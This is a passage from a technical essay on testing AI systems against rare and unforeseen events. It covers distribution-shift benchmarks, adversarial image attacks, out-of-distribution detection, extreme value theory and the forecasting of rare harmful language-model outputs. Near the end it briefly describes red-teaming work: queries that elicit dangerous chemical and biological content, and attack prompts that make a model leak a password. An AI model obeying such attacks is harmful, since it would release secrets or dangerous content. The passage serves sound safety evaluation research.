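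But this left many cartoons in the training data that weren't too close to any particular test image. In a later paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed whole styles, making one training set with only natural photographs and another with only renditions. Models trained on one style did much worse on the other, and the researchers concluded that a significant part of CLIP's performance came from training examples in the same style as the test. In their view, web-scale training creates an illusion of generalising to new domains.

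The two findings are compatible. CLIP can recognise a cartoon unlike any it has seen, provided it has seen many cartoons. This ability is useful because much of the long tail consists of new cases of familiar types. It offers less reassurance about events whose type is missing from the training data.

CLIP also shows that a benchmark can stop testing models on unfamiliar data even when its contents stay the same. ImageNet-R is a shift for a model trained only on photographs, but its images are mostly similar to what a model trained on the web has already seen. When a company doesn't publish its training data, outsiders can't easily tell whether the benchmark is testing its model on unfamiliar kinds of images.

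### Driving and language models since 2025

Recent driving benchmarks come closer to the extreme cases that the 2021 agenda addressed. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) regrouped about 45,000 scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, to test models that predict where the car and other road users will go next. In each of three tests, the researchers held back about 15% of the scenes and trained the models on the rest.

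The first test held back the scenes with the most background traffic, meaning vehicles and people that human annotators judged irrelevant to the car's behaviour. It then deleted that traffic, which ideally should not change a prediction. The second test held back the scenes that scored highest for danger to the car. The third used unseen roads that were simpler than the training roads, mostly long straight corridors, so its scenes were unfamiliar but not extreme.

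With a random split, average errors on the held-back scenes differed from those on familiar scenes by about 1% or less. On the dangerous scenes, the average error in the predicted end position rose by 11% and the collision rate rose by 26%. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path. On simpler roads, the position error still rose by 13%, so a shift can reduce accuracy without making the task harder in any obvious way.

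The models also ranked differently on accuracy and collisions. On dangerous scenes, Wayformer had the smallest position error of the five models, about 2.4 metres, but its predictions led to collisions in 6.6% of scenes. A deliberately crude model that used no information about the map or other traffic had an error of 11.3 metres but a lower collision rate, 5.3%. AutoBot, the smallest of the other four models, had the lowest collision rate, 3.2%, although this was 45% higher than its rate on familiar scenes. A robustness score based only on relative decline would penalise AutoBot for that increase, even though its predictions were the least likely to lead to a collision.

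Navarro and colleagues therefore report two scores. "Quality" compares a model with the crude baseline, and "stability" compares it with a copy of itself trained on a random split. For each type of error, they calculate

score = √(r_seen × r_unseen)

where r is the reference model's error divided by the tested model's error, on familiar and held-back scenes respectively. They then average over the types of error. The two scores ranked the models in nearly opposite orders. But a stability score above 1 doesn't mean that a shift had no effect. Wayformer scored 1.03 in the dangerous-scene test because removing dangerous scenes from training left easier familiar ones, on which it improved, and this outweighed its losses elsewhere.

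The dangerous scenes are the top 15% of one company's recordings, common enough that ordinary driving produced thousands of them. A much rarer event could easily be missing from the recordings. *LongComp* (2025), another driving benchmark, holds back unusual combinations of the car's own situation and the behaviour of others. Like the synthetic ship data, these are new combinations of familiar parts. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their three tests don't cover every shift a car may meet, and suggest adding changes of region and of the mix of road users.

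For language models, some of the clearest recent evidence comes from studies of probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is reliable. A working probe could help with the approach Hendrycks favoured from 2022, detecting trouble and handing over to a person. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier studies and found that 54% tested only one type of shift and that no two used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets. The tests also tended to use mild shifts, on which probes do best.

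They then trained more than 2,000 probes of their own. They scored each one by discarding the model's least certain answers first and measuring how good the remaining answers were. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0. On short answers from the language model Llama 3.1, one of the best probes scored 0.63 when its training questions came from the same dataset as the test. It scored 0.46 when trained on a mixture of other datasets and 0.32 when trained on a single different kind of task. The language model's own probability for its answer, which requires no extra training, scored 0.57 in all three cases. For this model, only one trained method beat it on unfamiliar data, and only under the mildest shift.

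Results for longer answers were close to chance on unfamiliar data, but they depended on how the researchers judged correctness. The same probe, trained on a mixture of other datasets, scored 0.14 instead of 0.03 when another language model graded the answers. Stacey and colleagues also found that some design choices, such as which layer of the model a probe reads, made little difference on familiar data but a large difference on unfamiliar data. A developer who tunes a probe only on ordinary tests may therefore miss the choices that matter most after a shift.

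An average score can hide weaknesses even without a distribution shift. If a rare topic makes up 2% of the questions, a model can fail all of them and still score 98%. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) divided the questions of 19 language-model benchmarks into topics and measured how evenly 36 models performed across them. Where performance was uneven, removing some of the repetitive questions often changed the overall score significantly, including on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark.

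### How closely do the scores follow known shifts?

The evidence fits a moderate version of the criticism well, in which improvements fade as a new situation becomes less like the ones developers prepared for. This pattern appears in image corruptions, in CLIP's difficulty with a missing style and in the probes, so it isn't limited to one benchmark or to older image models. The strongest version, that a model improves only on the exact changes its developers trained it on, goes too far. Training on artificially altered images also helped with paintings and real blur, and CLIP kept most of its advantage after researchers removed the images closest to the tests.

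Researchers could allow for this if they knew in advance how far a new situation was from the familiar ones, but that distance is hard to judge. Stacey and colleagues ordered their five training conditions by expected difficulty. They placed training on several datasets for different tasks further from the test than training on one dataset for the same task, yet the Llama probe scored 0.35 after the former and 0.26 after the latter. Variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than an obvious resemblance to the test. Mintun and colleagues could measure distance more directly, but only because they already had the corruptions.

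A benchmark score is useful evidence of how a model would handle a grey swan if the test includes the same kind of event, and weaker evidence if it includes only a related one. Developers can strengthen this evidence by testing several unrelated shifts, since an improvement that appears in all of them is less likely to come from a chance resemblance. Nobody can compare the test with an event that hasn't been described, so even a very high score gives no estimate of how the model would perform in such an event.

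## Can a test capture an event that nobody foresaw?

A benchmark can't include an event that is a black swan to its designers, because they either never imagined it or thought it impossible. This is the main objection to the 2021 agenda's proposal to test models against black swans. The usual reply, which is correct, is that an event can be new to a model even if the tester knows about it. But such a test only helps with future surprises that resemble the ones testers have invented.

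### The objection to black swan benchmarks

The strongest form of the objection is that a good score on such a benchmark is no evidence of how a model will handle black swans, and could even make them more harmful. If a hospital stops checking a model's output because the model passed a test of rare cases, patients have less protection against the rare cases that the test left out.

Taleb makes a related complaint about stress tests in finance. In a passage from *Antifragile*, reproduced in Farnam Street's *lucretius problem*, he describes risk managers who treat the worst recession, war or interest-rate move on record as the worst that can happen. They overlook that each of these events "exceeded the worst case at the time" (fuller excerpt in Value Investing World, 2020). He names the mistake after the Roman poet Lucretius, and in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* he compares it to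 a fool's belief that the tallest mountain he has seen is the tallest in the world.

Records can be broken even when the underlying risk stays the same. If 150 years are statistically alike and independent, each is equally likely to be the worst, so there is a one in three chance that the next 50 years will bring something worse than anything in the past 100. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) adds that estimates of risk have errors, as do the estimates of those errors. Ignoring these errors leads people to underestimate tail risk, so they should treat the future as more fat-tailed than the past.

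This complaint is mainly about the size of events. A bank could respond by testing itself against a recession twice as deep as any on record, though such a recession would still be a grey swan. The objection to black swan benchmarks also covers events of an unknown kind, which nobody can produce by making a known event bigger.

Some benchmark designers accept much of this. In Shifts 2.0, Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that data cannot sufficiently cover the variety of real conditions. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which they take to mean that no model can be robust to every kind of shift. Any fixed benchmark is then a sample of particular shifts. They therefore score models on uncertainty as well as accuracy, giving a model credit for signalling low confidence where it is wrong so that a person can take over.

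### Surprises that only the tester knows about

If different people build and test a model, the testers can invent a strange event, keep it out of the training data, and measure how well the model performs on it. Shifts 2.0 does something like this with its brain scans. Developers can tune their models on shifted scans from Ljubljana, but the final test uses scans from Lausanne, which differ from both the Ljubljana scans and the training data. The Lausanne scans are unpublished for privacy reasons, so researchers have to submit their models to a server that runs the test.

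*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, including Hendrycks, 2019) reports an experiment on whether a model trained to resist one kind of attack also resists kinds it was not trained on. In its real-world example, advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

An attack in this sense is a search for the change, within some limit, that is most likely to make a model mislabel a picture. The two standard attacks change individual pixels. The L∞ attack may change every pixel, but none by more than a set amount. The L2 attack limits the combined size of all the changes, so it can change a few pixels a lot. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on pictures that an attack has altered.

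Kang and colleagues trained 48 models against eight attacks, using 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. They treated six of the attacks as unforeseen for models trained only against L∞ or L2 attacks, which limit changes to pixels. One of the six was L1, which limits pixel changes in a different way, and another warped the picture. They invented the other four, which altered JPEG-compressed data or added simulated fog, snow or patterned noise. The snow attack adjusted its snowflakes to do the most damage, and it fooled models with lighter flakes than those in ordinary simulated snow.

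They scored each model against an attack A at six strengths:

score(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies from training on A itself)

If a model's accuracies against an attack add up to 120 percentage points, and those of the models trained on that attack add up to 300, the score is 40. The held-out score is the average of these scores over the six unforeseen attacks.

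| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Score against L∞ | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit of 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit of 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, limit of 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit of 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2 together, strongest limits | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

These results support the reply to the objection. Training against L2 raised the held-out score from 14.0 to 50.7, and it helped against warping, snow and patterned noise, which look nothing like L2 changes. But a large gap remained, because models trained on the same attack they were tested on scored above 80 and often above 90. Training against L2 also did not substantially help with fog, which can't be seen from the average score.

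As Kang and colleagues raised the L∞ limit in training from 4 to 16, the score against L∞ rose by 17 points while the held-out score fell by about 5. A developer who tested only against this familiar attack would have thought the model was becoming more robust. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice as much computation as training on L2 alone and added only 0.2 points to the best held-out score.

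A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) expanded the collection to 19 attacks, reserving eight for the main test and leaving the others for tuning defences. New attacks included overlaying the rings of wood grain, shifting bands of colour, and scattering coloured polygons over the picture. The score is now the average accuracy under the eight attacks, so it isn't comparable with the earlier version's score.

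An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.6%, compared with 10.0% after L∞ training and 13.9% after L2 training. The best model was DINOv2, a large model that learned from unlabelled images, which scored 27.7% without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-huge, another modern model without such training, got every picture wrong under the L∞ attack but averaged 17.7% on the main test. General progress in image recognition therefore brought some robustness to these attacks, as it did with ordinary corruptions. ResNet-50 scored only 1.8% when trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, although this combination had helped it so much with drawings and sculptures.

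### Would a real surprise resemble the held-out ones?

The held-out score predicts performance on future surprises only if those surprises are like a random draw from the collection that the testers built. Kaufmann and colleagues make this assumption explicit by representing the attacks a model will face after release as a finite list of equally likely attacks, which gives any attack outside the list a probability of zero.

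Even if the assumption were true, eight attacks would be a small sample. DINOv2's accuracy ranged from 14.2% against snow to 46.2% against the coloured polygons. With that much variation, the standard error of its average is about five percentage points, and its accuracy against a ninth attack could be almost anything up to about 60%.

A single attack can also decide which model looks better. A vision model trained against L∞ attacks scored 25.8% overall, just behind DINOv2, but the two differed widely on individual attacks. The L∞-trained model scored 52.6% under the JPEG attack, compared with 14.3% for DINOv2, and 8.1% under the polygon attack, compared with 46.2%. If Kaufmann and colleagues had not thought of the polygon attack, the L∞-trained model would have scored higher overall, 28.3% to 25.1%. A buyer choosing between the two for unforeseen conditions can't tell from these averages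 which one is safer.

A real adversary won't pick attacks at random either. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, define an unforeseen adversary as one that can do everything the developers expected and something more. If N(x) is the set of pictures into which an adversary can turn a picture x, the expected loss is

L_N = average over x of the largest loss within N(x)

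A test against known attacks gives only a minimum for the worst-case loss. Including unforeseen attacks can't lower that loss, and could make it much larger.

The collection also leaves out whole types of surprise. All of its attacks alter a photograph while the right label stays the same, and Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human volunteers that the pictures kept their meaning. This excludes a stop sign on the side of a bus, where the picture is clear and only the right response has changed. It also excludes flaws in how several programs interact, such as the one behind the Flash Crash. Kang and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't guarantee robustness to all conceivable attacks.

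Held-out attacks also become less useful as tests of surprise once researchers publish them, because other developers can train on them or on similar attacks. Kang and colleagues advise against training on the six test attacks, but a developer who follows that rule may still choose methods because they do well on the test. A hidden test stays useful longer, and a new team of testers can invent surprises that the first team would have missed. Both improve the sample of surprises, but it still includes only cases that somebody imagined.

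### What counting can establish

Perhaps testers don't need to imagine the dangerous event. They could run a system on a huge number of ordinary cases, and unforeseen events might turn up by chance. How many cases would they need?

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each case, independently of the others. The chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

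p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record of n cases would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n an upper bound with 95% confidence. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the testers need 4.7 million trials.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing alone can't show that software is reliable enough for uses such as flight control. A common target for flight control software is one failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines running in parallel.

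Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if someone starts out regarding all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another s hours is t/(t + s). The chance of a second failure-free period as long as the first is therefore only one half. The same formula works approximately for a large number of trials, so after 3 million trials without a failure, there is about a 23% chance that the next 10 million will also have none. Popular AI systems can easily handle far more cases after release than anyone tested beforehand.

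The trials also have to be independent. If a team makes 3 million driving scenes by varying the lighting in 3,000 originals, and the model's success depends mainly on the original, the effective number of trials may be close to 3,000, which would make the bound about one in a thousand.

Another estimate concerns novelty instead of failure. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 road scenes into kinds and find 300 kinds that occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next scene is of an unseen kind at

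(number of kinds seen once) / (number of cases) = 300 / 10,000 = 3%

We can see why by removing one scene at random from the record of 10,000. The other 9,999 include a scene of the same kind unless that kind occurred only once, which is true of 300 of the 10,000 scenes.

This is an estimate of the total probability of events that the engineers have never seen and may never have thought of. It is useful because it shows roughly how incomplete the data are when there is a long tail of situations. But it depends on how finely people sort the scenes. If they count a stop sign on a bus in the rain as a different kind from one in sunshine, more kinds will occur only once and the estimate will rise. It also doesn't measure how much harm the unseen kinds might do, and when losses have a heavy tail, most of the expected harm could come from that 3%.

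Both methods assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. Suppose 3 million trials without a failure have put the failure rate below one in a million. After release, one case in a thousand comes from a new source, such as a country with different road signs, and the system fails on 10% of those. The overall failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the bound, even though the testers calculated correctly. An attacker can do more damage by finding a fatal input and submitting it every day. If that input turns up once in a billion ordinary cases, a test of 3 million cases has a 99.7% chance of missing it.

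### Black swans in an unchanging world

The dangerous events discussed so far were either missing from the test or arose when the world changed. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that black swans can also occur in a world that stays the same, because people misjudge how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Their main example is the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in 2008. In their account, only investors' perception of the bank changed in the last 72 hours before the bankruptcy. The example is debatable because a bank that depends on short-term loans is in real trouble once lenders lose confidence, so the change in perception also changed the bank's situation.

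Lee and colleagues use three Markov decision processes, the kind of model behind the "robustness gap" in *Position*:

- The ground model describes the world as it is.
- The human model describes the world as people perceive it, with distorted rewards and probabilities.
- The human-estimation model is what people calculate from the data they collect, which they perceive with the same distortions.

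The distortions come from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make decisions under risk. A function u turns the real reward R into the perceived one, and a function w does the same for probabilities. A combination of a state s and an action a is a black swan if it meets both of these conditions, with the second written here in simplified form:

- high risk: R(s, a) − u(R(s, a)) < −C
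- rare: the real probability of (s, a) lies between 0 and ε, but the perceived probability is 0

The analyst chooses C, a large positive number, and ε, a small one. Suppose that driving onto a certain bridge in a flood would cost $1,000,000, but the road authority thinks it would cost $100,000. The real reward is then $900,000 below the perceived one, so the event counts as high risk if C is $500,000. It is also rare, and therefore a black swan, if it happens once in 100,000 trips, ε is one in 10,000, and the authority thinks it can't happen at all. This can be true even if the bridge, the river and the weather stay the same.

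The definition's psychology is less well supported than its mathematics. Lee and colleagues illustrate prospect theory with people who give a rare loss too much weight, paying a premium of 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 when the expected loss is only 10. The distortions in the definition, by contrast, shrink both the probability of a rare loss and the perceived size of a large one, so someone with them would refuse this insurance. People sometimes ignore rare dangers and sometimes exaggerate them, so the definition describes one possible error and doesn't show how common it is.

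Several theorems show that distorted perceptions don't change which choice looks best if a decision has a single step or the world has only two states, because the distortions preserve the order of the rewards and of the probabilities. With three states and two steps, the distortions can change the choice. Longer chains of decisions and more complicated worlds leave more room for the plan that looks best to be wrong.

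Another theorem concerns learning from experience. As people collect more data, their estimates converge on the human model, but not on the real world. The remaining gap in expected reward is at least proportional to

[(R_max − R_bs) × ε_min − R_bs × ε] × (R_max − R_bs) × C / R_max²

R_max is the largest possible loss, R_bs is the loss above which people underestimate losses by more than C, and ε_min is the probability of the least likely black swan. The gap therefore tends to grow with the degree of misperception. But the bound is informative only if the expression in square brackets is positive. Since ε_min can't exceed ε, that requires R_bs to be less than half of R_max, so people must badly underestimate every loss in at least the upper half of the possible range.

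Lee and colleagues conclude that people need to correct their perceptions more often when the misperception is larger and black swans are more frequent. A simpler calculation shows the effect of frequency. If a black swan has probability p at each step, the chance of meeting one within t steps is 1 − (1 − p)^t. To keep this chance below 1% when p is one in 100,000, people would have to correct their perceptions about every 1,000 steps. If p doubles, they would have to do so about every 500 steps.

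But nobody who perceives p as zero can work out this schedule, because they would conclude that no correction is ever necessary. The theorem also assumes that the system can reach any state from any other in a single step, which is rarely true outside simple models. Lee and colleagues leave the procedure for correcting perceptions to future research.

If they are right even some of the time, tests that only vary the environment miss a source of black swans. A team might test a delivery robot in snow, fog and darkness but give each collision a small penalty and leave out children because it believes none will be on the pavement. Testing in more kinds of weather won't expose either mistake. The team would have to vary its own assumptions, for instance by scoring the same runs again with much larger penalties for collisions, comparing its expected frequencies with independent records, or asking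 outsiders which events it has wrongly ruled out. The failure at Knight Capital fits this account, because the dangerous old code was already on the server and the firm didn't expect it to run.

### Can a system learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

In 2022, Hendrycks placed unexpected events under anomaly detection. This seems to avoid the objection, since a detector can flag an event without identifying it, but detectors also learn from examples, and theorists have asked when such learning can succeed.

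Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved several impossibility theorems, while noting that their conditions may not hold in some practical cases. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe the problem as follows. During training, the learner sees examples from a familiar distribution only. Later, a fraction q of the inputs come from an unfamiliar one. The detector's error rate is

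error = (1 − q) × (share of familiar inputs flagged) + q × (share of unfamiliar inputs missed)

Detection is learnable if some method can, with high probability, bring this error arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value, given enough familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones. The same method has to work for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that the theorist allows.

If the same input can come from both distributions, no detector can be perfect. For example, a pressure reading of 50 might come from a healthy machine or from one with a new type of fault. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection can be unlearnable even when the two distributions never share an input, which disproved an earlier conjecture by Fang and co-authors. Any finite set of examples has gaps, and the data are not enough to tell whether an input in a gap is familiar or strange.

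Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies further than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. Suppose the examples are engine temperatures of 60, 75 and 90 degrees, and τ is 5. The detector accepts 55–65, 70–80 and 85–95. It will never accept an unfamiliar temperature, but it will wrongly flag a familiar one, such as 67, until it has an example within 5 degrees. These false alarms disappear as examples accumulate.

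If the familiar inputs also fall within a limited range, theorists can state in advance how many examples are enough, but the number can be enormous. When the measurements vary independently, covering a range ten times as wide as τ takes roughly ten examples for one measurement, 1,000 for three and 10 billion for ten. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection is learnable under some other conditions, such as when the two distributions don't overlap and the probability density of either one changes smoothly.

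These positive results may explain why detectors often do well in experiments. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the benchmarks may have convenient properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The original objection then applies again, because the people who built those benchmarks also chose what would count as unfamiliar. No one can check that an event they haven't imagined will be at least τ away from the training data. A simple detector should catch the surprises that are very far away, but others will look routine, as the orders that Knight's server received did.

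### Probabilities for unforeseen events

People still have to decide how much to spend on guarding against an event they call unforeseeable. LessWrong's *Black Swans*, a reference page on a forum about reasoning and AI, points out that anyone whose decision depends on how plausible an event is has in effect given it a probability. If a company that cares only about average costs refuses to spend $1 million on a measure that would certainly prevent a $1 billion loss, it is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 0.1%, even if nobody has estimated it.

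In *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, an appendix to *Antifragile*, Taleb argues that estimating a probability as exactly zero is inconsistent, because an estimate has an error. A probability can't be negative, so the error can only push it upwards. For example, suppose an engineer's model rules out a certain failure, but the engineer accepts a 5% chance that the model is wrong and, in that case, a 1% chance of the failure. The overall probability of the failure is then 0.05%, or one in 2,000, rather than zero.

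This advice shows that the definition by Lee and colleagues is too strict in requiring a perceived probability of exactly zero. Someone who gave every event a probability of at least one in a trillion could never meet a black swan on that definition, even if an event's real probability were a million times higher. Yet that person would be nearly as unprepared for the event as someone who assigned it zero.

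It is also easier to give a probability to unforeseen events as a group than to any one of them. The Good-Turing estimate provides that probability when conditions are stable. When they aren't, people have to rely on judgement, and two careful analysts might put the yearly chance of a serious unforeseen failure at 0.1% and 5%. For a loss of $100 million, the expected yearly cost would be $100,000 by the first estimate and $5 million by the second. Either figure could help a company decide how much to hold in reserve or how many people to employ as a check on the system, but an engineer couldn't turn either into a test case, because neither describes what would happen.

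## Can the chance of a rare failure be estimated from ordinary tests?

Researchers can estimate the chance of a failure that never happened in their tests, but they have to make assumptions about cases they haven't seen. If n trials produce no failures, they support only an upper bound of about 3/n on that chance. To learn more without running more trials, researchers either measure how close each test came to failure and extrapolate, or make failures more common and then correct for the change. Both approaches have given useful estimates for language models. But an extrapolation can be far too low if real use includes a kind of input that the tests lacked, and a search for failures can miss them altogether.

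### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with events near or beyond the largest on record. For example, engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements.

An analyst first chooses a high threshold u and sets aside every loss below it. For each remaining loss, the analyst records the excess y, which is the amount by which the loss exceeds u. For most common distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a single formula:

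P(excess greater than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the probability falls. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, with tail index α = 1/ξ. As ξ approaches 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, losses cannot exceed u − σ/ξ.

Suppose 1% of losses exceed a threshold of 100 and σ is 50. A loss above 1,000 exceeds the threshold by more than 900. With ξ at 0.5, the bracket is 1 + 0.5 × 900/50 = 10 and the exponent is −2, so one in 100 of the losses above the threshold also exceeds 1,000. Since 1% of all losses pass the threshold, the overall chance of a loss above 1,000 is 1 in 10,000.

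| Shape ξ | Share of losses above 100 that also exceed 150 | Chance that a loss exceeds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 42% | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 0 (limit) | 37% | about 1.5 in 10 billion |
| −0.1 | 35% | zero, because no loss can exceed 600 |

The four tails look much alike just above the threshold, where most of the data are, but differ greatly further out. With k losses above the threshold, the standard error of the usual estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. If 100 of 10,000 losses exceed the threshold, an estimate of ξ = 0.3 has a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.55. Even with σ fixed at 50, the chance of a loss above 1,000 could be anywhere from 1 in 38 million to 1 in 7,700.

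A million losses would narrow the range to between about 1 in 66,000 and 1 in 37,000, but about 20 of those losses would be above 1,000, and counting them would estimate the chance nearly as well. A lower threshold would also provide more data, but the formula may not hold for ordinary losses.

### From a small test to a large deployment

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times may comply on the next attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this randomness to learn more from a small test. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model's response would show an unwanted behaviour. This "elicitation probability" is informative even if every response in the test was harmless.

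They converted each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. On this scale, the share of queries above a given score tends to fall exponentially in the tail (the case ξ = 0), so the logarithm of that share falls along a straight line. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the riskiest query by the same factor. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10^(−6) and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^(−4). Then −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast for the riskiest query in 10,000 is therefore about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and for the riskiest in 100,000 about 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%.

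To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a variant of Claude write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability of a harmful output from any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, up to nearly 1,000 times as many as in the sample. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling whole responses.

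Forecasts from 100 queries were off by a factor of about 100 on average, and those from 1,000 queries by a factor of about 20. Overall, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. Given the average error, the other 28% of all forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of those large misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

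The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Those from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because small chances add up over many queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. That calculation assumes independent queries and fixed conditions. The result also depends on whether "failure" means only harmful responses or also includes gibberish and failures to refuse.

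### When the test lacks the worst kind of prompt

The forecast assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that even if they do, a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt that a much larger deployment will contain. The line then describes only the other prompts, so the forecast can be much too low.

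They tried the method on real user prompts that a filter had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. The earlier experiments probably went better because each set of queries came from a single instruction to a single model, whereas real users ask for many different things.

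Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that forecasts of its rare failures become accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, 0.32% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest, so a sample of 44 prompts would miss them about 87% of the time. They trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. On new passwords, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

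A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The method also needs a deployment-sized set of prompts for training, so the developers must already have examples of the rare prompts. It could reduce the work needed for later forecasts, but it can't prepare a model for a kind of attack missing from that set.

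Estimates get worse when deployment inputs differ from test inputs. When Schwarzer and Niekum took the password test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks, the squared error rose from about 3 to 14. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme scores, if the deployment is large enough. Checking that ordinary traffic looks the same as before therefore gives little protection.

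### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation. Researchers draw cases from an altered source q, in which failures are common, and correct for how much more often each case occurs there than in the original source p:

estimated probability = (1/n) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the cases x that fail)

Suppose a failure occurs on one input in a million, and an altered source of inputs makes every failing input 100,000 times as likely. About 100 of 1,000 inputs from the altered source will fail. Each failure is given a weight of 1/100,000 to correct for the alteration, so the weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 inputs gives the original failure rate of one in a million. Without the alteration, a test would need several million inputs to find a few failures.

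In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this approach with extrapolation. They fed random sequences of tokens, the word fragments that the models process, to three very small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was that a particular token became the model's top prediction. They chose tokens for which this had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

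The two importance sampling methods used the model's gradients, which indicate how its output responds to small changes, to find inputs that favoured the chosen token. The main extrapolation method did not need to find such inputs, because it split the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and combined every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turned 65,536 real inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the method counted how many would produce the token.

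Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a search for inputs that produce the rare output can fail completely. For example, if a program scrambles its input with a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to work out by treating the outputs as random.

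Their ranking depended partly on how they measured error. Their measure was infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody has those probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison with a measure that can handle zeros and found that importance sampling often estimated the rarest probabilities as exactly zero, which is the most dangerous error for a safety test.

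The researchers also adapted a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one case in ten gets part of the way to failure, one in ten of those gets further, and so on for six steps, the probability of failure is one in a million, and a modest sample is enough to estimate each step. This method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad. When underestimates were much worse, the older extrapolation method did better because it tended to overestimate. A company deciding whether to release a model may therefore prefer extrapolation, while one deciding which of many alarms to investigate may prefer splitting.

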